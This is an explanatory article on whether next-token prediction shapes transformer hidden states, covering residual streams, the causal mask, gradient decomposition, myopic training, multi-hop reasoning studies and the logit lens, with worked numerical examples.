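# Does Next-Token Prediction Shape How Transformers Represent Each Token?

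## How a decoder-only transformer turns each token into a prediction

Most large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are decoder-only transformers, a type of neural network. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust its behaviour.

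At every layer, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. What these vectors contain is a result of training the network to lower its prediction error, not of anyone's specification. Since that error depends only on next-token probabilities, one might expect the vectors to be more or less complete guesses at the next token. Researchers disagree about how far that is true.

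### From tokens to vectors

If each word is one token, the text "the cat sat on the" has five tokens. The model has a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019) and an embedding matrix with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2). The model looks up the row for each of the five tokens, and these rows, called embeddings, are the first vectors in the network. The two embeddings for "the" are identical until GPT-2 adds a different vector for each position. Most newer models instead encode position during the attention step.

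The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2. A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, so after layer 10 the vector at "cat" is

embedding of "cat" + all the updates from layers 1 to 10.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network do this. Deleting information would make sense because space is limited. A hidden state has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, but the layers together compute far more quantities than that. We therefore need to explain why a model would keep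 information there that its next prediction doesn't need.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

Each layer makes two updates. The first comes from attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors called a query, a key and a value. To update "sat", a head takes the dot product of the query at "sat" with each of the keys at "the", "cat" and "sat", divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values at the three positions, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at "sat".

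Suppose the weights are 0.1 for "the", 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "sat". Most of the update is then what the value matrix extracts from the hidden state at "cat", perhaps that the subject is an animal. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and values determine what it copies. The later words "on" and "the" don't affect this update, because a rule called the causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier positions.

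The second update comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector responds to some pattern in the hidden state and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, and feed-forward layers often transform it or retrieve facts. Modern models also normalise the hidden state to a standard scale before each of the two steps.

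### Reading out the prediction

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which is the dot product of the hidden state with that token's output vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of just "mat", "floor" and "moon" and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

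The last hidden state is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of every attention head and feed-forward layer. Multiplying this sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding the results. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the score for a token such as "mat" can therefore be split into a contribution from each term. The final normalisation complicates this a little, but for a given input it amounts to a fixed rescaling.

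*The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a review last updated in April 2026, treats DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 as structurally similar to GPT-2. Their designers changed how the model encodes position, how attention heads share keys and values, and which nonlinear function the feed-forward layers use.

### The one-place offset

During training, the model processes a complete text, such as "the cat sat on the mat", so each position has its own target, the next token.

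| Position | Starts from the embedding of | Must end as a prediction of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | cat |
| 2 | cat | sat |
| 3 | sat | on |
| 4 | on | the |
| 5 | the | mat |

The vector at "cat" therefore starts by representing "cat" and must end up predicting "sat". Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, see a built-in tension between these roles. Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream keeps carrying the current token forward, while training rewards a final vector that predicts the next token.

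Positions 1 and 5 both hold "the", but the model must predict "cat" at one and "mat" at the other, so it needs its layers to tell them apart. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. That model would have to make the same prediction at both positions, and could at best learn how often each word follows each other word. The direct route from embedding to unembedding also exists in full-sized models, where it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". Since passing "Barack" through both steps should favour "Obama", the unembedding is not the embedding run backwards, despite its name.

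Training scores all five predictions in one pass. The loss at position 2 is −log p("sat"), where p is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It comes to about 1.39 if the model gave "sat" a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. The total is the sum over positions:

loss = −log p(cat | the) − log p(sat | the cat) − … − log p(mat | the cat sat on the)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of the entire continuation after the first word, so the smaller this sum, the higher the probability the model assigns to that continuation. Each term measures how well the model predicts one next token, but training adjusts the same weights to lower all the terms at once.

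After training, most of these predictions are unused. If a user enters "the cat sat on the", the model predicts the sixth word from the last layer's vector at the final position. The predictions at the first four positions aren't needed, because the user has already supplied the second through fifth words. The hidden states at these positions still matter, because later positions use their keys and values.

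In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained models on text with meaningless "pause" tokens scattered through it. For specific tasks, they then appended 10 or 50 pauses to the prompt and ignored every prediction before the one at the last pause. The hidden states at the earlier pauses could therefore help only when later positions attended to them. A one-billion-parameter model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat the standard version on eight of nine tasks. So a hidden state can be useful even when its own next-token prediction is ignored, at least if the model has been trained for this.

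### One matrix or two

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use a single matrix for input and output, so the same vector represents a token as input and scores it as a possible output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, trace the practice to 2017 work on older recurrent networks. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, while larger Qwen3 models, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two matrices. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. The two matrices make up over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, compared with about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

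With tied embeddings, next-token prediction directly shapes the input vectors. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They fitted a linear map between the embedding matrices and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tied matrix scored 0.719 against the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 against its input matrix. The two OLMo versions were trained on slightly different data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia showed the same pattern (0.637 against 0.507). The tied matrix is probably closer to the output matrix because the training signal from the output end is much stronger early in training. When the researchers scaled up the signal from the input end, this bias toward the output matrix shrank.

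*Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular in untied models, which implies that the residual stream carries a token from one space into another. The two matrices still share some structure, since in the untied OLMo their similarity rises from 0.01 to 0.57 after a linear map aligns them.

### How researchers look inside a hidden state

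Much of the evidence on what hidden states contain concerns features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that the size of a hidden state's component in that direction tracks the property. For example, one direction could represent "singular noun". Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, count any direction in the residual stream as a feature, whereas Barez and colleagues require that the direction also affect what the model does.

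A researcher can test whether a model represents "singular" by collecting hidden states at thousands of nouns, labeling them singular or plural, and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe does well on nouns it hasn't seen, the hidden states contain the information, though the model may not use it in any later step. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, also warns that complex probes may infer features the network itself doesn't use. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, and often train the same probe on random labels as a check. If it learns those just as easily, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the model represents the feature. A probe's failure isn't conclusive either, since the probe may be too weak to recover information that is present.

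Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention: the researcher changes the hidden state in the middle of a run and watches the output. One kind erases. If *w* is the direction that the probe found and *h* the hidden state, replacing *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / *w*·*w*) *w*

removes everything along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If the model now continues "the cat" with "sit" as readily as with "sits", it had been relying on that direction. If nothing changes, the matter stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Another kind swaps. The researcher runs the model on "the cats", copies the component along *w* into a run on "the cat", and checks whether the verb moves towards the plural. Erasing tests whether the model needs the information, and swapping tests whether the information is enough to move the output. Neither is perfectly clean, since a direction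 can carry more than one property and the researcher has to choose the layer and position in advance.

### What "shaped by the next token" can mean

Three claims tend to run together in discussions of this subject, and they need different evidence.

If a model has been trained only on next-token prediction, that training almost certainly shapes its hidden states, since the model learned its weights by minimizing that loss. How it shapes them is an open question. Training can change a hidden state because the prediction made from it was poor, or because training signals reached it from the predictions at later positions.

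A much stronger claim is that a hidden state contains only information about the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this a reasonable expectation and note that earlier work confirmed it on certain synthetic tasks. But it is false for OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on next-token prediction using only lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model only has to predict a legal next move, and at any moment many squares don't affect which moves are legal. Probes can still read the state of those squares from its hidden states, though less accurately than the state of squares that do.

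The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If this gives sensible candidates for the next token, the state is readable as a next-token guess. The method can fail even when the state contains only next-token information. For example, the state at "cat" after layer 10 might record only that "sat" is likely, but in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output, and a later layer might move this information into directions that do. The logit lens would then give nonsense at layer 10. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves room for such storage.

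A token's hidden state may hold other information even when it decodes clearly to a next-token prediction. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the state at "keys" might decode to "to" and also encode that the subject is plural, which is needed to predict "are" four tokens later.

Researchers hold two main views of what happens between the first layer and the last. In one, the model forms a rough guess at the next token early on, and each later layer refines it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes the other view, that the middle layers hold concepts that neither repeat the input nor predict the next token, and only the final layers shift to predicting the next token.

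## What the causal mask and the training loss require of a hidden state

The causal mask determines which tokens a hidden state can depend on, while the training loss determines which predictions the state helps make and therefore how training changes it. Together they rule out many possibilities for what the state contains, but they don't fully determine it.

### A later word cannot change an earlier state

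With a causal mask, the hidden state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. For example, the hidden states at "bank" are the same at every layer in "she walked to the bank of the river" and "she walked to the bank with her savings". The embedding of "bank" depends only on the word and its position, so it is the same in both texts. Layer 1 combines it with the embeddings of "she", "walked", "to" and "the", which also match, so the output at "bank" is the same too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. Because later tokens can't change earlier states, software can store the keys and values of earlier positions and reuse them for every new token.

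The information about meaning in the state at "bank" therefore has to serve both continuations. A useful state would presumably keep both senses available, perhaps weighted by how likely each one is after "she walked to the". When "river" appears later, the state at "bank" stays ambiguous, and the model can settle the meaning only in the state at "river" or at a later position, by attending back to "bank". In "the river bank", "river" comes first, so the state at "bank" can record the right sense from an early layer on.

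The causal mask is a problem for anyone who wants to use hidden states as summaries of text. Search systems often turn each document into one vector, for example by averaging the last-layer states of its tokens, and then compare vectors. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The states for "She loves summer" are identical in both because they can't reflect the words that follow, so averaging makes the sentences look more alike than they are.

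Their remedy, called echo embeddings, puts the sentence in the prompt twice, with an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence", and averages over the second copy only. The mask still applies, but the second "She" comes after the first "heat", so its state can carry information about the heat. To check that it does, Springer and colleagues built sets of sentences with identical beginnings. One ending paraphrased the ending of a query sentence, and another meant something different. Using the open model Mistral-7B, they averaged only the states of the shared beginning. In a single copy, these averages can't differ. In the second copy, the beginning of the sentence with the paraphrased ending was typically closer to the query. On a standard benchmark for text embeddings, echo embeddings improved scores by over 9% without further training and by about 0.7% after fine-tuning.

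### Information moves only to higher layers

Attention in layer 21 uses the states that layer 20 produced, at the same position and at earlier ones. If a result first appears at "bank" after layer 20, later positions can use it only from layer 21 on, however far along in the text they are.

When the model generates text, information from its upper layers can return to the lower layers only through the chosen token, which becomes the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, far less than a hidden state can hold.

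The restriction matters most for questions that need two facts in sequence. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They wrote 82,020 of these prompts and discarded the ones that a model could answer from a fragment like "The spouse of Imagine is". They then copied hidden states into an unrelated prompt that led the model to describe whatever entity the state represented. In the 32-layer LLaMA 3 8B, on questions it got right, the intermediate entity (Lennon) first appeared around layer 9 on average, at the last token of "Imagine". The answer (Ono) first appeared between layers 13 and 14, at the end of the prompt. On questions the model got wrong despite knowing both facts, the intermediate entity appeared only around layer 12. Four of the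 six models showed such a delay, though sometimes a slight one, and in the other two the intermediate entity appeared marginally earlier on the questions they got wrong.

If Lennon appears too late, the remaining layers may not be the ones that store facts about Lennon's marriage. Biran and colleagues tested this by taking a state from a later layer, putting it into an earlier layer at the same position and running the rest of the network again. This "back-patching" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. Some of these corrections may be luck, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. But the patch only gives the late state another pass through the early layers, without adding knowledge to the weights.

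In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training, and not just the number of layers, can cause a transformer to fail at two-step questions. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that combined some of them. It learned to answer new two-step questions only when the second fact came from the group used in two-step questions during training. For a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and a linear map from layer 5 predicted the final state almost perfectly. The upper layers had mostly learned to convert a finished answer into an output, so they couldn't look up a second fact. When the researchers made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the same layers in effect ran twice, the model could answer the questions it had failed.

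Models may not always work through one fact per group of layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the order for two-step questions but not for longer ones. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was decodable at the last token after 4.2 layers on average, while the first intermediate entity took 5.6 layers to appear at the subject of the question. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. That would let a model avoid the limit when it has strong associations to draw on.

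How much the limit matters depends heavily on the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that no model of 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat random guessing on about the simplest possible two-step question, which gave three birth years and three statements of the form "X was born in the same year as Y". Much larger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

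Appending the irrelevant numbers 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60%, and repeating the question helped other models about as much. These extra tokens let the model compute more states in parallel, but they add no layers, so they can't lengthen the longest chain of steps between input and answer. Repeating the question also lets even the lowest layers of the second copy use all of the first, as in an echo embedding. Writing out "John Lennon" before answering differs from both because it feeds the name back in at the first layer, so the second lookup can use every layer.

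Tirosh and colleagues built LIFT, a model that feeds more of its output back into its input than a standard transformer does. At each position, LIFT receives the usual token and a summary of its prediction from the previous position, made up of the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens. A small added layer combines the two before the first ordinary layer. This would normally make training slow, because each position would have to wait for the one before it. So the researchers took the summaries from a separate, already trained model, and switched to LIFT's own predictions towards the end of training. At sizes up to a billion parameters, LIFT beat standard transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and matched or beat those trained with the same computing power. The researchers chose to pass forward next-token predictions rather than raw hidden states because models that share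 a tokenizer can share probabilities, while each model's hidden states have their own coordinates.

### The gradient at the last layer

Training computes a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly, and then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The same calculation gives a gradient for each hidden state, which shows most clearly what the loss requires of that state.

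A hidden state after the last layer is used only for the prediction at its own position, because no later attention step can carry its information to other positions. Its gradient therefore comes entirely from the next-token loss at that position.

Leave out the normalisation for simplicity. Let *h* be the last state and *u*ₖ the output vector of token k, so that the token's score is *u*ₖ·*h*. If t is the token that actually came next, the loss is

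−log pₜ = −(score of t) + log(sum over all k of e^(score of k))

Raising the score of token k slightly changes this loss at the rate pₖ, or pₖ − 1 if k is the right token. Write yₖ for 1 at the right token and 0 elsewhere, and both cases become pₖ − yₖ. Since each score is a dot product with *h*, the gradient with respect to *h* is

W_Uᵀ(p − y) = sum over all k of (pₖ − yₖ) *u*ₖ

where W_U is the unembedding matrix, with the output vectors as its rows. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, derive the same expression and describe it as a weighted sum of token vectors, in which only the right token has a negative weight.

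Suppose the state at "cat" is (1, 0), the vocabulary has three tokens, and the next token is "ran".

| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability p | p − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| ran | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.245 | −0.755 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The gradient is 0.665 × (1, 0) − 0.755 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (−1, 0) = (0.575, −0.755). Descent moves the state in the opposite direction, (−0.575, 0.755), away from "sat" and towards "ran". A full step would take the state to about (0.425, 0.755) and raise the probability of "ran" from 0.245 to 0.49. The probability of "the" would also rise, from 0.09 to 0.15, even though "the" is wrong too. This is because its vector points directly away from that of "sat", and the push away from "sat" is much stronger than the push away from "the", since "sat" had much more probability.

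Training changes only the weights that produced the state. Katz and colleagues showed that the update to a feed-forward layer's first matrix adds or subtracts copies of the input the layer has just received, which changes how strongly it will respond to similar inputs. The update to the second matrix shifts the layer's output in the direction that reduces the loss. In the example, the last feed-forward layer would add more of (−0.575, 0.755) to its output the next time it received a similar state.

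The last state at "cat" is the sum of any earlier state at that position and the updates added after it, so a small change to the earlier state directly changes the last one. Every layer at "cat" therefore receives the same push, (−0.575, 0.755), as part of its training signal. In lower layers the signal has other parts too, because later layers and later positions also process the state.

### Three parts of the training signal

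In a text of 1,001 tokens, the model makes 1,000 predictions. The last-layer state at position 10 affects only one of them, but a state in any lower layer at that position can affect 991, the prediction at position 10 and the 990 after it, because later positions can attend to it. Many of these effects may be close to zero, but training on next-token prediction can still shape lower-layer states to help predict later tokens as well as the next one.

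The model uses the same weights at every position, so a change that training makes to reduce the loss at position 500 also changes how the model computes the state at position 10, even if no information passed between the two positions.

Rofin and colleagues separate these influences exactly. They choose one hidden state, at position i after layer k, and use a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value as it is when the model runs but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let Lⱼ* be the same loss with a stop-gradient on the chosen state. The two losses are equal, but the gradient of Lⱼ* leaves out every path that runs through that state. With ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the parts are:

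- direct: ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*
- pre-cached: the sum over all j ≠ i of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)
- shared: the sum over all j of ∇Lⱼ*

The direct part of the gradient comes from the state's own next-token prediction. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the state. Earlier predictions contribute nothing to this part, because the causal mask makes ∇Lⱼ equal to its starred counterpart when j < i. The shared part comes through paths that avoid the state. When the three parts are added, the starred terms cancel, leaving the sum of all the ∇Lⱼ, which is the full gradient.

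For example, a network with a single weight w might have two positions, with states h₁ = 2w and h₂ = 3w. The first prediction uses h₁, and the second uses both. Suppose the first loss changes at a rate of −0.5 as h₁ rises, and the second loss changes at a rate of 0.2 as h₁ rises and −0.1 as h₂ rises. For h₁, the direct part of the gradient is −0.5 × 2 = −1, the pre-cached part is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the shared part is −0.1 × 3 = −0.3. The full gradient is −0.9, so training will raise w. This also raises h₁, which lowers the first loss by more than it raises the second.

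Whether a part counts as direct, pre-cached or shared depends on the chosen state. The −0.3 is shared for h₁ but direct for h₂. For a last-layer state, the pre-cached part is zero. The split describes one training step, so finding out which part produced a given feature takes many steps.

### A feature that only later positions need

Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, show how a feature can be useless at the position where the model computes it. Suppose the text is a random list, "cat 7 dog 4 cat", and the next token repeats the number that followed the first "cat". A two-layer model can predict "7" as follows.

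1. In layer 1, a head at "7" attends to the position before it and adds "the previous token was cat" to the state.
2. In layer 2, a head at the second "cat" produces a query that matches keys containing "the previous token was cat".
3. The match is at "7", so the head copies "7" into the state at the second "cat", and the model predicts it.

At "7", the next token is "dog". The list is random up to there, so knowing that "cat" came before "7" doesn't help predict "dog". Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token would not compute it, and this feature fits that definition. The direct part of the gradient doesn't train the model to record it. That training comes from the loss at the second "cat", whose gradient passes back through the layer-2 keys to the state at "7" and from there to the weights of the layer-1 head.

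The list in this example is random, so the previous token doesn't help predict the next one, as it often does in ordinary text. For example, "City" is more likely after "York" if "New" came before it. A model could learn to record the previous token for that reason and, because it uses the same weights at every position, also record it at "7". Induction heads in a language model therefore don't prove that later losses trained the first step.

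The mask limits this kind of preparation, because the state at "7" can't depend on whether "cat" comes up again. The loss at later positions can only make the state more useful on average, across all the training texts with a similar beginning. This should favour information with many possible uses, such as who the subject of a sentence is, over information that helps only in one rare continuation.

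### Myopic training

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes a way to find out how much the later losses matter. The method, called myopic training, blocks the gradient from each position's loss to the hidden states of earlier positions, which removes the pre-cached part of every hidden state.

Myopic training is easier to understand if we treat each position as having its own copy of the weights. With three positions, the first loss depends on copy 1, the second on copies 1 and 2, and the third on all three. This gives six gradient terms, one for each loss and each copy it depends on. Ordinary training adds up all six and uses the total to update the one real set of weights. Myopic training keeps only the three terms that pair a loss with the copy at its own position.

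The cut affects only the gradients. When a myopic model runs, later positions still attend to earlier states. In the implementation by Wu and colleagues, a position computes the keys and values of earlier positions from copies of their hidden states, and no gradient can pass back through the copies. The later loss still trains the key and value matrices, so the model can get better at extracting information from earlier states, but it can't adjust those states to make the extraction easier. Rofin and colleagues place the cut after the keys and values, so in their version the later loss doesn't train those matrices on earlier positions either.

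Formally, myopic weights are a kind of equilibrium. If all earlier states are computed from those weights and then held fixed, no other weights would give a lower next-token loss, summed over positions. The "myopia gap" is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. Wu and colleagues prove that training with the cut leads to myopic weights, but the proof assumes that the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl and that predictions depend more on the present position's weights than on the past. Real transformers don't satisfy the first assumption, so the theorem motivates training them with the cut but doesn't guarantee that the resulting weights will be myopic.

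A large gap would show that preparation helps with the task. If the gap is small, a model can do almost as well without preparing, but an ordinary model may still prepare. Wu and colleagues measured a small gap for a small GPT-2 on ordinary text and a large one on a task they designed to require preparation.

### Which token is a lower layer optimised for?

People who work on these models have argued about how to describe this, starting with whether the model is optimising for token i+1 at position i in a layer below the last.

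One side argues that next-token prediction is the only objective, because every gradient starts from a next-token loss at the output. A lower layer may well compute things that help with much later tokens, but only as a means to better next-token predictions at those positions. On this view, it is misleading to attribute any other aim to the model.

Critics of this view reply that the next-token loss doesn't train every layer only to predict the next token. Only a small part of the network, at the very end, learns exclusively from the prediction at its own position. Training rewards states in earlier layers for being informative to any position that might use them, so those states have no particular target token. If the current token is a name, training may shape its state mainly to make the name easy to refer back to, and less to predict the token right after it.

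This second view could still explain a bias towards the next token. Position i is the best place to predict token i+1, because earlier positions lack the most recent token and later positions have access to token i+1, so they don't have to predict it. By contrast, many positions could store a fact about the subject of the text.

Both sides agree on the gradients, so their disagreement is mostly about wording. Every term in the loss scores a next-token prediction, but most of the predictions that a state below the last layer can affect are made at later positions. The second fact is more informative about what a particular state contains, because it removes the main reason to expect only a guess at token i+1.

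During pretraining the text is fixed, so the model's prediction at one position doesn't affect which token comes next. Training can therefore reward a hidden state for helping later predictions, but it can't reward the model for choosing a word that makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

### One use does not mean one kind of content

The dispute doesn't arise for last-layer states, because each is used only for its own prediction. They can still contain information which that prediction doesn't use. If the state in the earlier example had a third number, making it (1, 0, 5), and all three output vectors had 0 in the third place, the scores and probabilities would stay the same. The gradient would be (0.575, −0.755, 0), and because its third entry is 0, the loss wouldn't push training to remove the 5.

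In a real model such leftovers interfere somewhat with the prediction. The final normalisation rescales the whole state, so a large leftover shrinks the rest. If it scales the three numbers to an average square of 1, (1, 0, 0) becomes (1.73, 0, 0), but (1, 0, 5) becomes about (0.34, 0, 1.70), which gives a much less confident prediction. The layers can compensate by making the part of the state that carries the prediction larger. Also, with tens of thousands of output vectors, every direction may affect at least some of the scores, though there can be many directions whose effect is very small.

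Wu and colleagues found leftover information of this kind in two-layer transformers they had trained to sum a function of the ten previous inputs. The final state contained the required sum, but also the function's value at the current input and many of the earlier inputs. The model no longer needed these, and only the unembedding removed them.

In their echo-embedding experiments, Springer and colleagues compared sentences using last-layer states. They could identify which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third by averaging these states, even from a single copy of the text, as long as the sentences differed near the beginning. But when they appended one random token to each sentence, comparisons based only on the final token's state no longer worked well. We would expect this if that state mostly reflects what could follow the random token, although they didn't test this explanation.

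Even so, recovering the earlier text from a last-layer state wouldn't prove that the state holds more than its prediction. Tirosh and colleagues note that a full set of next-token probabilities ranks all the alternatives and retains much of the context that produced it. For example, after "she walked to the bank of the", a high probability for "river" and a low one for "moon" reveal a lot about the preceding words.

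## The view that every layer refines a guess at the next token

A last-layer hidden state is used only for the prediction at its own position. On the refinement view, earlier states differ from it mainly in holding rougher guesses at the same token. Supporters base this view largely on the guesses they get by applying a model's own unembedding to hidden states from its middle layers.

### The logit lens

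The method comes from a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*. Since each layer adds its update to the residual stream, the model's scores are

scores = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + all updates after layer ℓ)

where Norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

The lens returns the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. We can reuse the three-token vocabulary from the gradient example, with output vectors (1, 0) for "sat", (0, 1) for "ran" and (−1, 0) for "the", and again ignore the normalisation. If the state at "cat" after layer 10 is (0.5, 0.5), the lens gives "sat" and "ran" a probability of 0.42 each. If the later layers add (1.5, 0), the final state is (2, 0.5), and the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.81.

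nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 as it processed part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. In the earliest layers the top token was sometimes nonsense and sometimes a shallow guess, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle layers there was usually a "pretty good guess", which later layers adjusted. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175" it gave "million" and then a comma, although the text continued with "billion". So the guesses move towards the model's own output, which can be wrong.

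Because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, applying the lens to a bare embedding returns roughly the current token. After a single layer, however, the lens's probabilities already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones, but suggested instead that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space". This may be because the model has a fixed number of layers, so the longer its representation resembles the current token, the fewer layers remain to turn it into the next one.

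An addendum to the post weakens this claim by measuring, at two readers' suggestion, how highly each layer ranks the current token. Its rank fell quickly after the first layer, but often only into the hundreds or thousands, which is still high for a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's. The rank also varied with context, and it differed greatly among three commas in the same passage. The model kept an unusually strong trace of the rare word "plasma" in a text that later repeated it, perhaps because the model uses that trace to copy the word at a later position. The lens also can't detect any copy of the current token that the model stores in directions the unembedding ignores.

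Nothing about a transformer guarantees that the lens will work. A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and produce the same output, but the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why models tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Developers also usually train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but ten changes of size 0.1 add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so weight decay favours spreading a change over many layers.

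### Why each layer might improve the prediction

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put the view on a more formal footing, using an argument from earlier work on image classifiers. Suppose we read out a prediction after layer ℓ and compute its loss. If the later updates are small, then approximately

final loss = loss at layer ℓ + sum over later layers of (update · gradient)

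An update lowers the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative, so training should favour updates that point against the gradient.

Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine similarity between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, though that is far more than one would expect from random vectors with so many dimensions. Still, a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers push the prediction in the right direction, but most of each update either does something else or helps in ways this approximation misses.

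The same researchers deleted layers one at a time. Removing the first did serious damage, while removing any other barely raised the perplexity, which is e to the power of the average loss per token. We wouldn't expect such small effects if each layer performed an essential step in a long calculation. However, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites evidence that later layers partly repair the damage from removing an earlier one. If so, deletion understates how much a layer normally contributes.

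*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides evidence for the view in the upper half of the network. Its interventions suggest that layers there don't build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. This fits many separate adjustments to a prediction better than a chain of reasoning that runs to the last layer. It doesn't show whether the lower half works the same way.

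### Feed-forward layers as votes for tokens

If the residual stream holds a draft prediction, we should be able to read each layer's output as a change to that draft. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) read feed-forward layers this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Each entry of the layer's longer middle vector has a fixed vector *v*. An entry with activity *m* adds *m* times *v* to the stream, which changes the score of a token with output vector *u* by *m*(*u*·*v*). This multiplies the token's term in the softmax by e^(*m*(*u*·*v*)), so adding 0.69 to a token's score doubles its odds against a token whose score stays the same.

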